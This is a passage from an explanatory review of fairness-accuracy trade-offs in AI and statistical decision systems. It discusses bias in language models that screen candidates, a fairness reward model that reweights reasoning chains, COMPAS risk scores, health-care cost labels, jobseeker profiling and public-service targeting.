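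The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), a report from a US think tank, found a similar preference for women. Most models selected women slightly more often than men for promotions, university places and loans, but chose men and women about equally often for layoffs and evictions. Deleting the gender field reduced the preference without eliminating it, probably because the candidates' names still indicated their gender.

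Wang and colleagues suggest that the content of the later training explains why disabled candidates did worst. They examined the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model with fully public training data. About 4.6% of the examples mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples that argued for a group's equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three groups and one model's data. To test it, researchers could add examples about disability, repeat the training and see whether the penalty shrinks.

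The later training also made the models respond much more to qualifications, which had previously explained almost none of their choices. The weight on each qualification became roughly three to five times as large, the advantage for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. Relative to qualifications, then, sex and race gained only a little importance, and disability lost some. Much of the "amplification" in the study's title may have occurred because the models had been choosing almost at random and then learned to respond to the profile at all.

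This fits one possible explanation for the Chinese sentencing results, which is that models that respond to more details of a case become both more accurate and more biased. Wang and colleagues' study supports this explanation only indirectly, because they did not measure accuracy against correct or recorded hiring decisions.

The later training can make models favor a group on average but judge its members more harshly when their résumés contain little information. When a profile gave no work experience, this training made models mark down women, Black candidates and disabled candidates by a further 5% to 7%. Human employers often make similar assumptions when information is missing.

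### Weighting chains of reasoning by fairness

A model can reason through the same case several times and reach different answers. Taking a majority vote often improves accuracy, but if much of the reasoning relies on the same stereotype, the vote will not remove its influence. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) give more weight to answers with fairer reasoning. Unlike reweighting labels, which changes what a model learns, this method leaves the decision-making model unchanged and changes only how its votes are counted.

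Hall and colleagues first trained a small model, the Fairness Reward Model, to recognise biased reasoning:

1. They took about 4,400 questions from BBQ, a collection of questions that tempt models to answer with stereotypes, and had four Llama models reason through each one many times.
2. They split the reasoning into 255,000 steps and had GPT-4o-mini label each step as biased or unbiased. It marked about a fifth as biased.
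3. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to predict these labels. For any new step, it gives a score between 0 (biased) and 1 (unbiased).

To make a decision, the system produces 32 separate chains of reasoning about a case. Each chain's fairness score, r, is the average score of its steps. The system converts the scores into weights:

weight of chain k = exp(r_k ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(r_j ÷ τ)

It then adds up the weights behind each answer and chooses the answer with the largest total. The setting τ controls how much the fairness scores count. At a very high τ, all chains have nearly equal weight and the result is an ordinary majority vote. At a very low τ, the chain with the highest fairness score almost entirely determines the answer.

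For example, suppose 20 chains end in "high risk" of reoffending and have a fairness score of 0.70 because they treat the defendant's race as a risk factor. The other 12 end in "low risk" and score 0.93. A majority vote gives "high risk". With τ at 0.2, which Hall and colleagues used for Llama models, each fairer chain counts 3.16 times as much as each of the others. The totals are then about 38 for "low risk" and 20 for "high risk", so the decision changes to "low risk". With τ at 0.8, each fairer chain counts only 1.33 times as much, and "high risk" still wins by 20 to 16.

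Hall and colleagues tested the method on three tasks without training the reward model further. The first was to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data, and the second was to identify toxic comments on social media. The third, a stand-in for screening job candidates, was to predict people's occupations from their online biographies. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated the reasoning.

| Task | Change in disparity | Change in accuracy |
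|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, Black and White defendants | Gap in false positive rates fell by 25% to 75% | No significant loss |
| Toxic comments, by religion or sexual orientation mentioned | Gaps in error rates fell by up to 40% | Rose by about 4 percentage points |
| Occupations, women and men | Gap in true positive rates fell by more than 20% | No significant loss |

The disparity was largest for comments that mentioned Christians or Muslims. The gap in error rates exceeded 60 percentage points with a single chain and was even larger with a majority vote. Reweighting reduced the gap by more than 10 points, but most of it remained.

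The researchers also told the model to avoid biased reasoning, which improved fairness in some tasks but substantially reduced accuracy. This result is more direct evidence against relying on instructions than the credit study provides, although such a small model may follow instructions less well than GPT-4 Turbo did in the mortgage test.

The method also worked on Mistral 7B, although none of the reward model's training examples came from it. On the COMPAS data, accuracy rose by more than 10%. The overall gap in error rates shrank because false positive rates became more equal, even though the gap in true positive rates was larger than with majority voting.

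These results show that fairness and accuracy can improve together when some of a model's reasoning is both biased and unhelpful. They are weaker evidence about recorded decisions, because the COMPAS labels record whether people reoffended, the comment labels are annotators' judgments of toxicity, and the biography labels are people's occupations. If the labels had come from biased officials, the biased reasoning chains might have matched the labels better, and giving those chains less weight could have lowered measured accuracy.

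The fairness scores are also imperfect. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human reviewers on 75% of the steps they checked, while the reviewers agreed with one another on 88%. It tended to label any mention of a group as biased, even when the reasoning only repeated a fact from the case. In one COMPAS example, two chains of reasoning received almost identical fairness scores, 0.744 and 0.745, although the first mentioned a stereotype about Black defendants without relying on it and the second based its conclusion on the stereotype.

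More fundamentally, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer. A chain of reasoning could, without mentioning race, reach a harsher conclusion because the defendant is Black, and the reward model would score it highly. The smaller gaps in error rates suggest that the method does more than select explanations that sound unbiased. A stronger test would change only the defendant's race in each file and check whether the weighted decision stays the same.

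## Evidence from risk scores, health care and public services

Courts, hospitals and employment services used statistical predictions long before language models could process case files. Most research on the fairness of these predictions dates from 2016 to 2024, and estimates of how much performance is lost by making them fairer vary widely. The estimated loss was considerable in pretrial detention and close to zero in several public services. In health care, replacing a misleading label helped the group that the old label had disadvantaged. Most of these systems predict an outcome, such as an arrest or a medical bill, while the language models trained on triage files learned to predict nurses' decisions.

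### Pretrial detention

When ProPublica charged that COMPAS was biased, COMPAS's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for Black and White defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues confirmed this in their data from Broward County. Among those who scored 7 out of 10, 60% of White defendants and 61% of Black defendants were arrested again.

The estimates given earlier for the fairness requirements come from the researchers' own model, which ranked defendants by risk slightly better than COMPAS (AUC 0.75 against 0.73). The full results include a third fairness requirement and show how many lower-risk people each rule detained. Every rule detained 30% of defendants, and the baseline is a single risk threshold for all defendants.

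| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Because the number of detainees is fixed, a rule releases one higher-risk defendant for each lower-risk defendant it detains. The third requirement adds the least risk because it allows detention rates to differ between groups when their criminal records differ.

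These estimates count a violent crime only if it led to an arrest within two years. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could make White defendants look safer than they are. They consider this less of a problem for violent crime than for minor offences, because the racial make-up of people arrested for violence is similar to what victims and offenders report.

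### Is the cost overstated?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that such estimates mistake a loss of accuracy about arrests for a loss of accuracy about crime. Their argument has four steps:

1. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, particularly a violent one, but risk models learn who will be arrested.
2. US police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct. For example, Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users.
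3. A model that predicts arrests accurately therefore overstates the risk that Black defendants pose.
4. If a fairness constraint corrects the predictions by no more than the bias in arrests, it doesn't endanger the public.

This applies Cooper and Abrams's circularity argument to crime, and the logic is sound. Suppose a Black and a White defendant each have a 30% chance of committing a crime, and the police arrest 80% of Black offenders and 50% of White offenders. The defendants' chances of arrest are 24% and 15%. A court that detains everyone with more than a 20% chance of arrest would detain only the Black defendant. Separate thresholds could hold both defendants to the same standard of actual risk, even though they would look like unequal treatment.

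The disagreement is about how biased the arrest data are. The drug figures don't apply directly to the Broward County estimates, which count only violent crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research suggesting that arrests for violence are biased too, while Corbett-Davies and colleagues rely on research suggesting that these arrests roughly match offending. Neither team could measure unrecorded crime among the defendants it studied.

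Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained a series of models with increasingly equal rates of high-risk ratings for Black people and everyone else, then checked the predictions against later arrests. The table compares the most accurate model with the most equal one, using their published counts for 1,244 people.

| | Most accurate model | Most equal model |
|---|---|---|
| Black people rated high risk | 35% | 2% |
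| Other people rated high risk | 13% | 1% |
| High-risk ratings among the 441 people arrested again | 210 | 20 |
| High-risk ratings among the 803 people not arrested again | 90 | 3 |
| Predictions that match the arrest record | 74% | 66% |

The equal model achieved parity by rating almost everyone low risk. Rating everyone low risk would have matched the record 65% of the time, so the model had lost nearly all its ability to distinguish people by risk. Racial bias in arrests can't explain this loss. Of the 179 people who were not Black and were arrested again, the equal model rated only 8 as high risk, while the most accurate model rated 55 as high risk.

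A second version of the experiment, which used equalized odds, supports their argument better. Agreement with the arrest record fell only slightly, from 76.5% to 75.9%. The number of people wrongly rated high risk fell from 141 to 39, but the number wrongly rated low risk rose from 151 to 261. Whether this change is harmful depends on how a court weighs an unnecessary detention against a missed offender, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

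Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of high-risk ratings constant, but neither version of this experiment did. Its results therefore mix the effect of treating groups more equally with the effect of being more lenient to everyone. The argument that fairness requires a smaller loss of accuracy rests mainly on the evidence about policing.

### Do accurate models make bias worse?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a model trained to be as accurate as possible on a biased label will generally be more biased than its data, a claim directly relevant to language models. In their COMPAS data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high-risk, and the ratio rose to 2.66 in the predictions of a model trained on those data.

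Their explanation is that the model learned from biased arrest records. But the labels in this part of the study were COMPAS's own ratings, so the model was imitating another algorithm, not learning from arrests. The experiment shows that imitation can exaggerate a disparity, but it can't show that biased arrests were the cause.

The exaggeration can happen even if the data is unbiased and every label is correct. Suppose that everyone has either a 60% or a 20% chance of reoffending, depending on their file. Half of group A and a quarter of group B have the higher chance, so 40% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend. The most accurate yes-or-no model predicts reoffending for everyone with a 60% chance, which is 50% of group A and 25% of group B. The ratio between the groups is 1.33 in the actual rates and 2 in the predicted rates. If the model reported probabilities instead, the group averages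 would still be 40% and 30%.

Accurate models can also shrink a disparity. In the earlier bank example, the bank rejected 20% of group B's deserving applicants at random, but the model that best matched the bank's decisions approved all of that group's deserving applicants. It is therefore safer to claim only that yes-or-no predictions widen a gap when they round one group's chances up and the other's down, and close it when they round both the same way.

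The study also estimates that being Black raises a person's COMPAS score by 12% to 19% compared with otherwise similar people. The listed variables include age, sex, marital status and legal status, but not the number of previous arrests or convictions. Some of the estimated effect of race may therefore reflect differences in criminal records, which could result from biased policing.

A mortgage study is closer to the case of language models trained on decisions. As Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe, Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2023) trained a model on US lenders' approvals and denials from 2019. The lenders approved Black applicants less often, and the model increased this bias by more than 13%. The researchers then applied a method that makes approval rates more equal:

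| | Ordinary model | Model with more equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 17.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Black applicants approved | 4,722 | 12,494 |
| Other applicants approved | 148,611 | 157,679 |

Agreement with the lenders fell by about 3 percentage points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants. The false positive rate, here the share of rejected applicants whom the model approved, rose to 4.6 times its previous level. That increase would worry a lender, but the labels don't show whether the 7,772 additional Black applicants approved by the model would have repaid. The measured loss of accuracy may come partly from correcting unfair rejections and partly from approving bad loans.

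### Spending as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect of a misleading label in a commercial algorithm that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

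Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic enrolment, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if the algorithm had treated equally sick patients alike. In a separate experiment, they trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

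Costs understated Black patients' needs, so even a perfect prediction of next year's spending would have reproduced the gap in spending and left the problem unsolved.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found a similar problem with diabetes. They used a US health survey that recorded whether a doctor had ever diagnosed each person with diabetes and included blood tests for everyone. Black patients see primary care doctors less often than equally healthy White patients, so their diabetes is more likely to go undiagnosed. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk in every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The model's inputs included race and ethnicity, which had improved predictions when the label included blood tests but could not correct for a label that missed more cases in some groups.

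Adding inputs can make a model trained on a biased label worse. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite work by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) on leaving out inputs that predict that label. Among patients with the same current health, past spending mostly reflects access to care. Including it improves predictions of future spending but worsens predictions of medical need.

The same applies to a defendant's neighbourhood, which plays the role that the district did in the bank example. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that learns this difference in re-arrest will predict arrests more accurately but crime less accurately.

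### The Flemish employment service

Public employment services use predictions to decide which jobseekers to prioritise. The Flemish service in Belgium developed a model that estimates each person's chance of finding work. *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers* (Desiere and Struyven, 2020) compared how the model and traditional rules treat people of foreign origin.

They called the result an accuracy-equity trade-off. When the model was as accurate as possible, jobseekers of foreign origin who later found work were 2.6 times as likely as other successful jobseekers to have been wrongly classified as high risk. A lottery would have made this ratio 1 but been useless for finding the people who need help.

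The disparity can arise even though the label, whether a person found work, is largely factual. If people of foreign origin are less likely to find jobs, an accurate model rates more of them as high risk, including some who later find work. Discrimination by employers may be one reason for the gap. The prediction then reflects the labour market accurately but is a poor measure of how employable the person is.

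The size of the disparity also depends on the threshold at which the service calls someone high risk. Struyven's presentation *Digitalisation in Public Employment and Guidance Services* reports both low accuracy and high discrimination at low thresholds, so a service operating there could become more accurate and less discriminatory by changing its threshold. The presentation also distinguishes between using the model to offer support and using it to monitor people. A jobseeker wrongly rated as high risk may benefit from extra coaching but be harmed by extra checks.

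Achterhold and co-authors found that AMAS, Austria's model for profiling jobseekers, tended to overestimate women's chances of finding work, which put them in a group with lower priority for support. The model would have misclassified more than 30% of jobseekers. Most of the methods they tried made it fairer without making it less accurate. The model's weak performance may have helped, since a model that hasn't reached the best possible trade-off between fairness and accuracy can improve in both.

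### Four public services with negligible trade-offs

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes that can help only a limited number of people or places, so they rank them by predicted need and help the first *k*. The study used three models the researchers had developed with government agencies and a fourth they built from public data.

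| Programme | What the model predicts | Places (*k*) | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | Racial and ethnic groups |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Safety violation | 500 | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Student support, El Salvador | Dropping out of school | 10,000 | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
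| Help with crowdfunding for US schools | Request not fully funded | 1,000 | Poorer schools, and others |

In this setting, accuracy means precision, the share of the *k* places that go to people or projects with the predicted problem. Fairness means equal recall, also called equal true positive rates.

The team equalised recall by giving each group its own score threshold:

1. Train a model on older data and score people from a later period whose outcomes are known.
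2. Within each group, go down the ranking and calculate what share of the people in need the list has reached at each position.
3. Combine the groups, ordering people by that share instead of their score, and take the first *k*. This determines how many places each group gets.
4. Rank new people within each group and fill its places from the top.

In the unadjusted models, recall was 50% higher for White people in the outreach programme, and the disparity reached 250% in the school programme. The group thresholds greatly reduced these disparities on new data. Precision changed by at most one percentage point in each of the four programmes, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

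An invented example shows why the loss in accuracy can be so small. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups will go to jail, and a programme has 500 places. The model gives 300 places to group A and 200 to group B, and 60% of the people chosen from each group will go to jail. The programme therefore reaches 180 of the 1,000 people in group A who will go to jail, and 120 of the 1,000 in group B.

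To equalise recall, the programme moves 58 places from A to B. It drops the 58 people with the lowest scores on A's list, 31 of whom will go to jail, and adds the next 58 people from B, 29 of whom will. The list now includes 149 people from each group who will go to jail. Precision falls only from 60% to 59.6%, because the people dropped and added were all near the cut-off and had similar risks.

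A more elaborate method, which picked the best model for each group separately and combined the results, did no better. It was less reliable for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the outreach data. With so few people, a model could look better than it was, so the method gave the group too few places.

### Why the Flemish result looks different

The Flemish ratio of 2.6 comes from a model that had not been adjusted for fairness, so it is not comparable with the results that Rodolfa and colleagues obtained after adjustment. Their unadjusted models were also very unequal. Most fairness methods worked on the Austrian model, which suggests that predictions about jobseekers are not inherently harder to correct.

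The measures differ too. The Flemish figure concerns people who didn't need help but were rated high risk, while Rodolfa and colleagues looked at whether the list included the people who needed help. A programme can equalise one of these rates without equalising the other.

The length of the list may also matter. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that short lists are easier to correct because many people in need are just above and just below the cut-off. On a longer list, a programme may have to move the thresholds further to reach the same number of people. In one Flemish comparison, each selection method classified about a third of new jobseekers as high risk, far more than most short lists cover. The Broward County rules detained 30% of defendants and showed a clear trade-off between fairness and accuracy, which fits this explanation. However, when Rodolfa and colleagues tried different list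 lengths for the outreach programme, the trade-off was negligible at every length.

They also expect larger trade-offs when the data predict outcomes much better for one group than for another. Their four programmes are good evidence that a trade-off can be too small to matter, but they don't show how often this happens. The results are weak evidence about punishment, where wrongly punishing someone does more harm than giving someone unneeded help.

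### When people act on the predictions

In many of these settings, a person sees the prediction and makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) shows that this can change the effect of leaving group membership out of the prediction. If an organisation applies the predictions automatically, leaving it out removes the gap between otherwise similar people in different groups, but often makes decisions less accurate. If a person with mistaken beliefs about the groups makes the decisions, leaving it out can make them both less equal and less accurate.

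Suppose that group A really scores 2 points higher than group B on average, but an official believes the gap is 10 points. A prediction that ignores the group tells the official only how well people do overall, so the official still assumes a 10-point gap. Separate predictions for each group provide evidence against that belief. If the two groups are equally large, the official's new gap is:

new gap = (σ² × believed gap + (n/2) × τ² × true gap) ÷ (σ² + (n/2) × τ²)

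Here σ² is how much individual results vary, τ² is how uncertain the official is about each group's average, and n is the number of people in the training data. With σ² = 100, τ² = 4 and n = 400, the believed gap has a weight of 100 and the true gap has a weight of 800, so the new gap is 2.9 points.

| Average gap between the groups' assessments | Prediction ignores the group | Prediction uses the group |
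|---|---|---|
| Applied automatically | 0 | 2 |
| Used by the biased official | 10 | 2.9 |

The official's decisions also become more accurate, because 2.9 is much closer to the true gap than 10 is. The result depends on the official being willing to learn, so it doesn't apply to someone who dislikes a group or whose beliefs no evidence could change.

This result also depends on accurate labels. If the training data were biased decisions with a gap of 12 points, and the official treated them as correct, the same formula would raise the official's gap from 10 points to 11.8. A language model trained on recorded decisions could therefore strengthen a prejudice that a model trained on correct outcomes would weaken.

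Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 people who guessed how well others had done on a maths test. Each participant saw a test-taker's age, sex and education, along with the average score of a comparison group. Some saw averages for men and women combined, while others saw separate averages. Women had done better than men on the test overall. In the preliminary results, participants who saw combined averages rated women lower than men, while those who saw separate averages rated them about equally.

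The reason seems to be that participants misjudged how education relates to women's and men's scores. They were not simply prejudiced against women. When Gillis and colleagues compared men and women of similar age and education, participants with combined averages rated them about equally, and separate averages led participants to rate women higher. The experiment supports the general point that information about a group can correct a mistaken belief, but it is a weaker test of what happens when the decision-maker is openly biased.

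Judges, too, sometimes depart from risk scores. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite Stevenson and Doleac (2024) on Virginia courts, where judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave White defendants with the same score. They also gave sentences almost 30% shorter to defendants under 23 than to older defendants with the same score. A fair score would not have removed these differences, because they arose after the judges saw the scores.

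### Which cases resemble language models trained on decisions

The cases differ in what their labels record. A true outcome is the event the decision-maker wants to know about, such as a crime, and a proxy outcome is another event that stands in for it, such as an arrest.

| Case | Label | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|
| US mortgages | Lender's approval or denial | Decision |
| Diabetes, first label | Doctor's diagnosis | Decision |
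| Imitation of COMPAS | COMPAS rating | An algorithm's assessment, similar to a decision |
| Detention in Broward County | Arrest for violent crime | Proxy outcome |
| Extra care for patients | Medical spending | Proxy outcome |
| Mental health outreach | Jail booking | Proxy outcome |
| Housing inspections | Violation found | Close to a true outcome, but depends on the inspector |
| Jobseekers | Finding work | True outcome |
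| Student support | Dropping out | True outcome |
| School crowdfunding | Request not fully funded | True outcome |
| Diabetes, second label | Blood test or doctor's diagnosis | Close to a true outcome |

The mortgage model most resembles a language model trained on recorded decisions. Like the models trained on nurses' triage levels, it learned what officials chose, and its measured accuracy fell whenever its predictions differed from their decisions. The diabetes model trained on diagnoses is also similar, because a doctor had to see the patient and recognise the disease before the label could be correct.

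Medical spending and jail bookings are partly similar to recorded human decisions. They result from many decisions by doctors, insurers and the police, so unfair treatment can affect them in a similar way. The school and crowdfunding programmes are the least similar. Their small trade-offs show that an adjustment can improve fairness with little loss of accuracy when the label is sound, but this may not hold for a model that learns from biased officials.

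The diabetes survey also included blood tests, which showed whom the first label had missed. Records of decisions usually lack such a check. Lenders, for example, have no comparable data on the applicants they rejected.
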